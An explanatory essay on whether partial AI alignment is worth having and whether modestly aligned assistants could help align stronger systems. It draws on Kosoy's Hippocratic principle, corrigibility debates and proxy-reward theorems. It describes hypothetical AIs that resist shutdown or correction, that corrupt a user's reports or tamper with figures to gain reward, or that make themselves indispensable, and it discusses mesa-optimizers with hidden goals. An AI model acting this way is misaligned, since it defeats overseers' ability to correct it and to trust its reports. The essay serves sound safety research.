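# Degrees of alignment, and whether limited AI assistants can help align stronger systems

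## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what the people responsible for them want, and that keep doing so as they become more capable. Much of the writing on it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work, because people might not get a second chance if they give such a system the wrong aims. Writers often treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Another view is that it comes in degrees, and that even a modest degree would be worth having, partly because a modestly aligned system could help researchers achieve a higher one.

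Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) explains and criticizes the work of Kosoy, a researcher who looks for mathematical proofs that a learning algorithm would be safe. In the comments, someone (apparently Byrnes himself) stated this view briefly, writing that alignment "is not a binary" and sketching two grades of it.

At the lower grade, the AI helps a person work faster and better, and does nothing more dangerous than the person would have done unaided. At the higher grade, the AI pursues what its operator, or humanity, would want after ideal reflection. The commenter named two versions of this aim. One is the operator's "synthesized preferences", a consistent set of preferences built from a real person's partial and conflicting ones. The other is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on humanity's extrapolated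 preferences where these agree.

The commenter argued that if alignment researchers had AIs of the lower grade, those AIs would help them make AIs of the higher grade, a form of bootstrapping. Researchers would then need to build a safe assistant first, and could work out how to give a machine ideal values with its help rather than with today's knowledge and at today's pace.

The commenter also thought the lower grade valuable for its own sake. A path that "definitely" led there would be a reason to open champagne, and would solve a large and important class of problems, although researchers could not all retire afterwards. The word "definitely" matters, since plenty of methods might make an AI somewhat safer and the praise was for a sure one. What remained might even deserve a separate name, and the commenter tried out "radically superhuman safety and benevolence". The world before AGI has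 plenty of safety problems of its own, and an assistant that is merely no more dangerous than its user leaves those where they were. (Another participant drew the line elsewhere and held that only the higher grade counts as alignment, because alignment is about values.)

The commenter made the proposal in a few informal lines, full of "maybe" and "I dunno", under a post by Byrnes, who marked it as low in confidence. The commenter did not define danger or argue that a safe assistant would be good enough at research to make the bootstrapping work.

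### A researcher and an AI at one keyboard

In the post, Byrnes describes an arrangement from Kosoy's work that makes a good test case. A researcher sits at a computer and tries to solve a very hard problem, such as the whole technical problem of AGI safety. An AI can press the same keys through a software interface. At each step, the AI either acts or delegates, which for Kosoy means handing the next action to the researcher.

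The lower grade of alignment depends on comparing the AI's conduct with what the researcher would have done, and a keyboard makes that comparison about as simple as it can be. The two take turns and have exactly the same actions available, so the researcher could have sent any string of keystrokes the AI sends. Byrnes contrasts this with a person and a robot making onion soup together. They act at the same time, the robot moving a robot arm and the person a human arm, so comparing their conduct would first require translating one kind of movement into the other.

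The AI can still do harm through the shared keyboard, just as a person can, by deleting a year of data, sending a ruinous email or starting an untested program.

The researcher also reports how she thinks the work is going. She might estimate that, if she carries on alone for the next hour, she has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still working. She gives similar estimates for the next eight hours and the next month. The AI sees her keystrokes and her reports, so over time it can learn what she tends to do and which of her actions usually come before a rise in her estimated chance of success.

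### Policies, utility functions and reinforcement learning

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each possible action. People have policies too, even if they couldn't write them down. When the researcher gets stuck on a proof, she might have a 70% chance of trying a different lemma, a 25% chance of searching the literature and a 5% chance of going home. The *user policy* is the full set of these probabilities for what the person would do next without the AI.

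A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes each available action, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

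Suppose a solution to the researcher's problem is worth 1, no progress is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100. A bold experiment with a 10% chance of a solution and a 1% chance of disaster scores 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A cautious one with a 2% chance of a solution and no chance of disaster scores 0.02, so the agent chooses the cautious one. If the designers had set the value of a disaster at −1, the bold experiment would score 0.09 and the agent would run it. The agent's caution therefore depends on a number that the designers have to supply. Another difficulty, which Kosoy raises in a reply that Byrnes prints in his post, is that utility can depend on things the agent cannot observe. The soundness of a safety argument is plausibly one of them, since a subtly broken argument may look the same as a sound one.

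In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its policy toward actions that brought more reward. To find the best actions, it has to try many, including bad ones. This is harmless in a video game, where the system can lose repeatedly and start again. But when the system is doing research, some errors can't be undone, and a system that has to make every mistake once will make those too.

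### Outer and inner alignment

Designers may give a system the wrong objective, which researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. They may also give it the right objective but end up with a system that pursues something else, which researchers call a failure of *inner alignment*.

The keyboard is an easy example of the first. Suppose the designers reward the AI whenever the researcher reports a better chance of success. Her reports improve when the work goes well, but also when the AI talks her into a false belief or tampers with the figures after she has typed them in. Events like these, which make the user's reports untrustworthy, are called *corruption*. An AI might earn the highest possible reward entirely through corruption, and the fault would lie in the objective, because the AI would have done exactly what the designers rewarded.

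Kosoy's scheme gives the learning system a different objective, which is to predict accurately what the researcher will do next and how she will later rate her chances if she takes a given course of action. A simple fixed procedure then uses these predictions to choose the keystrokes. Byrnes considers this objective outer aligned. He argues that if the predictions were accurate, the system would be no more dangerous or manipulative than the researcher working alone. He assumes that the AI can affect the world only through its intended output, so it cannot, for instance, exploit a bug in the operating system to send messages of its own.

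Inner alignment is a question only for systems that are "trying" to do something, which here means that they predict the consequences of their options and choose based on those predictions. Byrnes distinguishes two ways such a system can acquire the wrong goal.

In the better-known case, engineers train a large network by repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score. A planner that nobody wrote may form inside the network, and its goal may be something that merely went along with a high score during training. Researchers call such a planner a *mesa-optimizer*. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans developed other goals, and many use contraception.

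In the other case, programmers write the planner themselves, but it relies on a model of the world that the system has learned from data. The programmers have to connect their intended goal to the right concept in this huge, unlabeled model, and their methods for doing so are imperfect. The analogy is to a single human life. Signals from the brainstem steer what a person learns, through some complicated mixture of blood sugar, social standing and much else, but the person may end up wanting to get out of debt.

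Byrnes notes that alignment in this inner sense concerns the goals behind an AI's outputs, not how well it performs. Good results therefore do not prove good aims, since an AI with the wrong goal could help the researcher faithfully for as long as helping her happened to serve that goal.

The commenter described the lower grade by what the AI *does*, which is to help without adding danger, while the higher grade depends on what the AI is *trying* to do. An AI could therefore meet the lower grade without caring about anything, as a good spell-checker does. It is much less clear whether something as capable as a research assistant could do the same.

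### What each grade would do at the keyboard

Suppose the researcher has an incomplete argument that a certain training method is safe. Left alone, she would probably try to repair a gap, run a small experiment, or look for earlier work on the same point. She might also, with a slight chance, lose patience and start a large training run with no safeguards.

An AI of the lower grade knows these habits and has seen that small experiments tend to be useful to her, so it writes the code for one in a few seconds and runs it. She gets a result by lunchtime that she might otherwise have had by Friday. The AI is no more likely than she was to start the large training run.

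That last qualification shows that the standard is relative to the researcher. A careful researcher gets a careful assistant, but a careless one may get an equally careless assistant, and someone who wants to do harm may get to do it faster. The standard also needs a unit of comparison. If the researcher and the AI would each make one grave mistake in a thousand steps, they are equally dangerous per step. But if the AI takes those thousand steps in an afternoon, it could cause that day a disaster that she might have needed a year to reach. The proposal's wording does not settle whether this makes the AI "more dangerous".

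Byrnes uses the keyboard example only for the lower grade of help, but it can be extended to the higher one. An AI of the higher grade would treat the researcher's habits as evidence of what she wants, and would not be bound by them. If ten more years of thought would lead her to conclude that her whole line of work speeds up dangerous systems more than it protects anyone, the AI would drop her argument now and start on something else, perhaps typing things she would never have typed and could not at first understand. This would help her in a way that a faster version of her present self could not, provided the AI has judged her correctly. But the definition does not limit the damage if the AI is wrong, because it no longer compares the AI's actions with what she would have done alone. An AI acting on humanity's reflective preferences instead of hers may also have reason to work against her.

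### Three questions

The proposal depends on whether the lower grade of alignment can be specified and built. Specifying it requires a precise meaning for "more dangerous" and a decision about whose judgment determines what counts as danger. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which requires that an AI not make things worse than if the user acted alone, relies on the user's own beliefs to judge this. Building such a system is a separate difficulty. Byrnes interprets Kosoy as hoping to prove that the system's outputs will be good enough, so that its internal workings would not matter. Byrnes expects attempts at such a proof to fail for any class of algorithms with an inner alignment problem until researchers address that problem directly.

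An assistant can save time by speeding up typing, coding and literature searches, but alignment research also needs new ideas. Byrnes suspects that an AI able to invent such ideas would have to set itself subgoals and plan toward them, and that much of the danger comes from such planning. If he is right, the assistants that are easy to keep safe may help least with finding new ideas, which is the hardest part of the work.

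Finally, the top of the scale is not clearly defined. The commenter's description of the higher grade lists the operator's preferences, then CEV, then "whatever". That is reasonable in a comment, but these options differ greatly. One person's considered wishes can conflict with everyone else's, and "after ideal reflection" doesn't specify who reflects, for how long, or what the AI should do if people still disagree afterwards.

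## Whether partial alignment is worth having

A system can be partly aligned in several ways, and an improvement in one may do nothing for the others. So the terms "lower grade" and "higher grade" can be misleading, because they imply that every higher grade brings a system closer to full alignment.

An AI's values may come close to people's without matching them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Almost any system would count as misaligned by that definition, though some would be much less misaligned than others.

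A system may also serve people well only under certain conditions. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that alignment depends on a system's circumstances and power. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is aligned while it stays contained. Even people are only conditionally aligned with themselves, since others can get them to act against their own interests.

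The lower grade is based on yet another measure, how much danger the AI adds. The spam filter adds little danger even though it has virtually no values, while a powerful system that shared nearly all of its user's values might add a lot.

Armstrong gives an example of this in *ALBA: can you be aligned at increased capacity*. Suppose a reward function fits human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people thought to test. People use it to train a weak agent, which helps train a stronger one, and so on. Each agent has the same objective as the last, so each passes every check on its values. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over and, still pursuing that objective, pushes the world into untested circumstances where a high reward no longer corresponds to human happiness.

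One reader answered that a system aligned with people's underlying values would stay aligned however capable it became. That is true, but engineers can't distinguish such a system from the one in the example by testing it in ordinary circumstances. Armstrong accepts that engineers could probably preserve alignment from one system to the next if the tasks and available actions stayed the same, but they build the next system because it can do more.

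### Aligned with what?

The target can vary too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, lists ten possible targets. An AI could do exactly what its user says, what she meant, what she would want, or what is best for her. Four more targets apply the same distinctions to society. The last two are an all-round good-natured helper, modeled on the genie in *Aladdin*, and a system that applies fixed rules regardless of the consequences.

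Suppose a researcher tells her AI assistant to delete all failed experiments, and one of them holds the only evidence of a safety problem. An assistant that follows her instructions literally deletes it. If she only meant to free disk space, an assistant that follows her intentions keeps it. An assistant that serves the public might send a copy to a regulator against her wishes. This last assistant is no more aligned with *her* than the literal one, and she might reasonably think it less aligned.

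Mowshowitz concludes that designers can choose at most one main target, because the targets conflict. A commenter replied that people serve their families, communities and themselves at once, and that an AI could improve on several targets together even if it could not be perfect on all of them. This seems right for everyday work, but it doesn't help in a case like the deleted experiment, where the assistant has to do one thing or the other.

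Mowshowitz also distinguishes several strengths of alignment. "Fragile" alignment, which he thinks developers can already achieve, holds in familiar situations but fails in strange ones. "Friendly" alignment means that the system cares about people, at least to a significant extent. "Strict" alignment means that it follows its instructions to the letter, which could go very badly if the instructions are poor. These don't form a single scale either, since a system could be strict without being friendly, or friendly but quite disobedient. The same commenter fairly complained that the list mixes engineering methods with descriptions of behavior, which is another reason to doubt that one number could express how aligned a system is.

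### The dispute over the word

In the 2021 thread, the participant who reserved the word "alignment" for shared values still saw a use for more limited kinds of safety. One was corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it, alter it or switch it off. In this participant's view, corrigibility might help lead to aligned systems, provided the people in control kept their own values in the meantime, but it would not count as alignment.

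The commenter who had proposed the two grades gave a thought experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. If you made an exact copy of yourself by duplicating the state of your brain, it seems common sense that the copy would be aligned with you. The commenter argued that an AI using a method called quantilization should also count as aligned, because it stays close to your own behavior. Such an AI chooses at random among the best-scoring fraction of the actions you might have taken anyway.

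The step from the copy to the AI is weaker than it looks. An exact copy has both your behavior and your values, so either side of the dispute can use it as an example. The AI reproduces only the behavior, and it selects from that behavior according to a score. The commenter borrowed Armstrong's idea that alignment holds only up to some level of power, and suggested that confidence in such a system's alignment might fall as the selection became stricter. The commenter also suspected that the disagreement was only about terminology. Another participant mostly agreed, and thought such a system would be safe while it resembled a slightly lucky version of the person, but that with more selection it could become an unaligned intelligence that picked human-like actions because they suited its purposes.

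Other writers use "alignment" broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count corrigibility and safe shutdown among the alignment problems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), does not ask for "complete alignment". His earlier notes allow that people could solve the problem by controlling superintelligent systems that never shared their values. In this broad sense, the lower grade is a kind of alignment. Calling it alignment doesn't settle whether it is worth having, which depends on what happens when a system has only part of what people want.

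### What one missing value can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. A resource constraint prevents her from having unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The person has to act on the world through a robot. She gives it a *proxy*, a utility function that mentions only some of the attributes she cares about. The proxy is the robot's only connection to what she wants. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the constraint, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible.

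If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the robot could raise its score by lowering the attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have converged.

The paper illustrates the model with a service that recommends content and cares about four things, among them advertising revenue and the well-being of its community. A version with only these two shows the effect. Let the service's true utility be revenue plus well-being. The two draw on a shared budget:

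revenue² + well-being² ≤ 100

The service starts with low revenue and high well-being, neither of which can fall below zero. Its designers tell the robot to maximize revenue, which is easy to measure.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the robot helps, because the service had been neglecting revenue. The benefit peaks when the two are equal and then disappears, while the proxy keeps rising. Someone who watched only the proxy, or who stopped watching after the first few steps, would think the robot was working well.

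The service ends up only moderately worse off than it began, because well-being cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers the case where this floor is much lower. Suppose revenue and well-being can total at most 4, and each contributes 1 − 2^(−amount) to true utility. Each extra unit helps less than the one before, and each unit below zero hurts more. With 2 of each, true utility is 1.5. If the robot raises revenue to 6 by pushing well-being down to −2, true utility is about −2. With revenue at 14 and well-being at −10, it is about −1,022. As the floor drops, the final result gets worse without limit.

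Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under a fairly general condition, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, maximizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually drive utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. The condition is also necessary, since without it a robot could maximize some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. The result does not depend on how the robot optimizes. It also holds for a proxy that covers ninety-nine attributes out of a hundred, so the share of a person's values that a system has learned is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

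The model is about values that the proxy leaves out entirely. Giving a value slightly the wrong weight can be much less serious. If the proxy in the table counted well-being at 90% of its proper weight, the robot would stop at revenue of 7.4 and well-being of 6.7, and true utility would be 14.12 out of a possible 14.14.

However, a small error in the reward can also ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or move on to the terminal goal, which is what people want. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If M is 1,000 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the terminal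 goal earns about 1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 50. Because the agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step, it stays at the instrumental goal forever and never reaches the terminal goal.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use their model to look for remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything that the proxy does not mention, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But in the example above this would leave the robot with nothing to do, since the budget is fully spent and the robot can raise revenue only by reducing well-being. They also expect the rule to be hard to apply, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

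The other remedy is to let the person step in at regular intervals, look at the state of the world, and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This is not enough by itself, because the robot could wreck an attribute that the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain on the proxy, before she had time to react. In the worst case, the best she can do is switch it off at once. The remedy therefore also needs an assumption of efficiency, which means that the robot never sacrifices anything unless the proxy benefits.

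The person can then choose her proxies by *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility she gains from an attribute for each unit of budget it uses. At the start of the table, the sensitivity of revenue is 0.25 and that of well-being is about 0.05, so revenue is a sensible proxy. She should stop the robot when both attributes reach 7.1, where their sensitivities are equal. Stopping there gives the best possible result, even though the same incomplete proxy ends in a loss if nobody intervenes. With more attributes, she repeats the process with a new proxy at each step. If the robot can also hold the unmentioned attributes steady, she can reach the best possible state by always trading off the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one.

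These guarantees hold only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. They also require a person who can see what is happening to attributes that her proxy leaves out, which is difficult with something like community well-being. Finally, the robot must not hinder her from changing the proxy, so an assistant with incomplete values is much safer if it is corrigible.

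### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

Corrigibility could also be partial, and a slightly incorrigible system might become less corrigible over time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that it is more likely to become more corrigible. He uses the term broadly, for an AI that helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control.

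Christiano points out that an agent usually prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's values will tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It knows that its picture of those preferences is imperfect and that the overseer would like the picture to be better, so it tries to improve it. Many slightly different starting points should therefore lead to the same place. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

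The argument works only if corrigibility is fairly easy to learn, and Christiano thinks it is. An AI does not need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want it to switch off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts such an AI with one that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it happens to share with its overseer. A slight difference in those values would make it the overseer's adversary.

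*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the possibility that human values have a similar basin, which would make a near match of values less dangerous than the theorem suggests. Since people value being able to correct their machines, an AI with accurate enough values should want them to have that ability. But the basin might be wide in some directions and very thin in others, so that only some small errors would correct themselves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses the problem that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. It proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. The AI scores its options by the reward it predicts it would get if it could block a change without giving anything up, so it gains nothing by actually blocking one. This suggests that designers have to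 build corrigibility in rather than expect it to follow from roughly correct values.

Armstrong's main objection, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), is that "keeping the user in control" is hard to define. He imagines a valet whose elderly employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his estate. The employer won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which ones to put on top. The valet could offer a representative selection, but if the employer is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, it is unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control. An AI that could talk anyone into anything in a pleasant hour could also control people without lies or threats. Armstrong concludes that a strong form of corrigibility requires the AI to work out what people truly value, which is the problem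 that corrigibility was supposed to avoid. He still thinks moderate versions could be useful for AI advisers while people develop something better.

Christiano replied in the comments that the user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants to change her beliefs, she can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it has to keep its story consistent through every further question, and such deception would be a flagrant failure rather than a subtle one. A series of such questions should show whether the AI is corrigible or constructing an elaborate deception. Armstrong was not convinced, since a truthful answer can also mislead. The valet could truthfully say that he is helping his employer to write the will as well as he can.

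Another commenter raised a problem that does not involve deception. Suppose an honest AI gives slightly too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. The user questions it and gets sincere answers, but its case is so clear that she adopts a mistaken value. The AI remains corrigible to her with her new values, so nothing corrects either of them. Christiano agreed that the basin can move in this way, but he defines corrigibility by the current user and treats the gradual change of her values as a separate, less urgent problem. His reply is reasonable for an assistant that people use for a few years of technical research, but less reassuring for one that advises them on what to value, since small errors in that advice could accumulate.

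Training may also fail to produce the disposition that Christiano describes. Nobody can measure a motive directly, so training can't reliably penalize every small lapse. An AI might sincerely want to help its supervisor but privately make one exception, in case he ever tries to hurt someone it cares about. The exception would seem harmless because the case would probably never come up, but the AI would no longer be fully corrigible. This example is only hypothetical, but the ravine is also an informal picture, and Christiano offers no proof of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people and then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a rule it could reconsider. But he grants that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures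 in the learning itself, which may be most likely in unfamiliar situations.

### How much alignment is enough

Christiano's argument is therefore most convincing for systems whose work people can still check, and these may be the ones that matter most for bootstrapping. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about motives. He takes seriously the worry that training gives AIs strange drives that could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems, but he is less troubled by it for AIs of intermediate capability, which he thinks could contribute most to safety research.

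Carlsmith's standard for success is also limited. It requires that people avoid losing control to AI and still get access to the main benefits of superintelligence. It doesn't require methods that would work for every more powerful future system, because people could ask the first safe systems for help with the next, or learn from them that nobody knows how to go further safely. He says that people have "handled" the problem if they build superintelligent agents without losing control, but can use them safely only for certain tasks, such as research in mathematics, or under tight restrictions. This is an application of Armstrong's conditional alignment. It is worth having as long as somebody knows the conditions and can enforce them, but a more capable successor would need a new assessment.

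A close but imperfect match of values is much less dependable as a goal in itself. It may be harmless in a weak system or one that people can stop in time, but in a powerful system that nobody can correct, a single missing value may be enough to cause disaster.

The lower grade of alignment has an advantage here because nobody has to write down everything that people value. The researcher doesn't wipe her colleagues' data to free up computing time, but an AI that maximized the chances of success she reports might, because her reports never mention her colleagues. An AI that stays close to what she would have done will usually leave the data alone, even if it doesn't know why she does.

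## The rule that an assistant must not make things worse

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which she proposed in March 2021, turns the idea of adding no danger into an exact requirement. On average, and by the user's own beliefs, the AI must not leave things worse than if she had acted alone. As a formula, this means that for every T:

average over worlds υ of (value at T if the user acts alone − value at T if the AI acts)₊ ≤ ε

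The symbols have these meanings:

- υ is a possible world. It settles how the environment responds to actions, how the user would behave and what she values.
- The average gives each world its probability under ζ, the AI's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with.
- The value at T is how good the situation is from the user's point of view in world υ. Each of the two values is itself an average over chance events within that world. In one case the user policy picks every action, and in the other the AI does, including any choice to delegate.
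- T is the event at which somebody stops and measures, such as "an hour from now". It must be certain to happen whoever acts.
- The small plus sign means the positive part: keep the number if it is above zero, and otherwise replace it with zero.
- ε is a small allowance for harm.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Compared with the user working alone, the AI gains 10 in one and loses 2 in the other, perhaps because it deletes old files that she needs only in the second. Its mean effect is +4. But taking the positive part of the loss in each world counts the gain as zero, so the measured harm is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, and the AI fails for any ε below 1. If the rule averaged first and took the positive part afterwards, the measured harm would be zero and the AI would pass. Kosoy's version stops an AI that is unsure what its user wants from risking harm for the sake of a larger gain.

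The rule still tolerates some risk. With ε at 0.01, an AI may do something that causes a loss of 100 in one world out of ten thousand. Gains and losses can also cancel out *within* a world, because the formula compares averages there.

The rule must hold for every T, so an AI can't pass by looking good at one convenient moment. In the earlier case, a researcher and a much faster AI each make one grave mistake per thousand steps on average. If she takes four steps in an afternoon and the AI takes a thousand, the chance of ruin by evening is about 0.4% if she works alone and 63% if the AI does. With T set to that evening, the AI fails unless its work also did enough good in the same world to outweigh the risk.

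An AI that delegates every action satisfies the rule but helps nobody. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that harmlessness is not enough, because an algorithm that does nothing is also harmless. People will need AIs strong enough to defend them against dangerous ones. She therefore uses the rule as a constraint on an AI that otherwise maximizes the user's expected utility. She has sketched an algorithm based on quantilization that would satisfy the rule and still be useful.

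### The case for running such an AI

Suppose you have a Hippocratic AI and could either run it or keep thinking about other designs. Kosoy argues that, by your own judgment, running it is at least as good. You might keep thinking without the AI, so the baseline already includes that option, and the AI does no worse than the baseline, to within ε.

The argument assumes you know that the AI follows the rule. If you are only 90% sure, and a failure would mean a loss of 100, running the AI carries an expected loss of 10 that the formula doesn't include. More thinking might then be worthwhile, because it could make you more certain.

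"At least as good" also means good in the user's judgment. If the researcher wrongly believes that a training run is harmless and useful, an AI that starts it for her has not made things worse as far as she can tell. She has a reason to run the AI, but a colleague who sees the danger does not. Kosoy responds that acting rationally just means maximizing your expected utility given what you believe. This is a good answer for the person deciding, but not for the other people her decision affects.

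One commenter had a different worry, that an assistant bound by its user's evaluations might have to avoid the best moves in a game like chess, or choose moves that she likes for the wrong reasons. Chess engines beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad. Kosoy replied that a user can trust a move without understanding it if she knows that it came from an exhaustive search of the game. Kosoy accepts that her method would play less well than an engine that simply tried to win, but thinks it might be good enough. However, alignment research rarely offers a check as strong as exhaustive search.

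In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, a reader pointed out that Kosoy's example algorithm also needs a well-calibrated user, meaning that events the user calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. Kosoy agreed. Her approach is to solve the problem under generous assumptions first and then relax them.

### What the designers have to get right

Designers want an AI to be corrigible in case they made mistakes in building it. Kosoy sees a paradox in this, because mistakes bad enough to ruin the AI's alignment might well ruin its corrigibility too. No design can survive every possible mistake, so she holds that corrigibility is well defined only relative to some assumption about what the designers got right.

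Carey (2017) gives a numerical example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The background is a result from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an AI uncertain about a person's utility can have a reason to let her switch it off, because her order is evidence about what she values.

In Carey's game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI calculate this value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI then expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person tells it. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the remaining cases can make up. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive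 to obey it.

Programmers can do better by hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command. The person then asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. She gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach the risky outcome in a way that the command doesn't stop, the faulty version does so and the expected loss returns. Carey recommends looking for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than of an entire prior and reward function.

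Kosoy's own assumption is that the AI has reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. This is more demanding than assuming a small module, but less demanding than assuming a perfect reward function. The information can be incomplete, so people may later want to alter the AI.

Suppose the researcher wants to install such a change. The AI estimates an 80% chance that the change is a mistake that will leave her worse off by 5, and a 20% chance that it is an improvement that will leave her better off by 5. Resisting has a mean effect of +3, so an ordinary maximizer would resist. But the measured harm of resisting is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is too much for a Hippocratic AI with a small ε. It may resist only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. Kosoy argues that it can't become that confident if its information is reliable and the change really is beneficial.

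The rule does allow an AI to resist a change that it is almost certain would do harm. Kosoy accepts that an AI could in theory be right to resist, though in practice she would treat resistance as an enormous red flag. She also notes that a corrigible AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed it needed correcting.

Other work supports keeping safety separate from the quantity that an AI maximizes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which an agent can take actions such as switching itself off or rewiring its own reward. The paper proves that maximizing a single reward function cannot meet all five of its criteria for corrigibility across these environments. It instead proposes several ranked objectives, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives.

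*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which presents the method, defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, systems given such goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no change came. This definition fits Kosoy's point, since somebody has to specify correctly which updates are proper.

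Byrnes distrusts Kosoy's indirect route to corrigibility, in which one proves that the AI will score well on its objective, then infers that it won't seize its off-switch because doing so would score badly. He feels that corrigibility has been "magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack, including those nobody has listed, as long as its assumptions hold. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, while Kosoy has to make assumptions about people and what an AI can learn about them.

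### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar rule in 2020. Take a set S of goals that a person might have. An AI is *non-obstructive* for S if turning it on does not reduce her ability to achieve any of them:

for every goal P in S: expected payoff for P with the AI on ≥ expected payoff for P with the AI off

In both cases, she follows her best plan for P. A calculator passes this test. But if she asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones whatever her taste, the AI is obstructive, because for most tastes she would have done better alone. It has probably also manipulated her. An AI that took over and enforced her present values would also fail, since it would block most of the other goals she might have had. Turner sees corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction. Designers don't know exactly what people want, and an AI that people can correct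 leaves them able to pursue many different goals.

Kosoy agrees that the ideas are close. She describes a Hippocratic AI as non-obstructive at every moment, for all the values and beliefs that the user could plausibly have given what the AI knows. But her formula also weighs how likely those values are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user has some unusual goal, in which case the AI would leave the user worse off by 5. Under Turner's rule, the AI is obstructive if S includes that goal. Under Kosoy's rule, the measured harm is 0.05, which passes if ε is 0.1. Turner's rule is stricter about goals in S but doesn't protect any others. It also concerns what would actually happen, so an AI could fail it through bad luck. Kosoy's rule concerns expectations, which designers have more hope of proving something about in advance.

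In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) studied a formal version of non-obstruction that compares letting an AI continue with shutting it down. They proved that an AI is non-obstructive, across all changes in a person's values that don't make her less watchful, exactly when it meets two conditions. It must always shut down when she asks, and it must ensure that she asks whenever shutting down would be better.

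An AI could meet both conditions by making itself indispensable. If it runs a city's electricity and switching it off would cause a blackout, a sensible person won't ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutting the AI down not leave people worse off than a neutral level. Kosoy's formula seems less exposed to this problem because it compares the AI with a user who has managed without it from the beginning.

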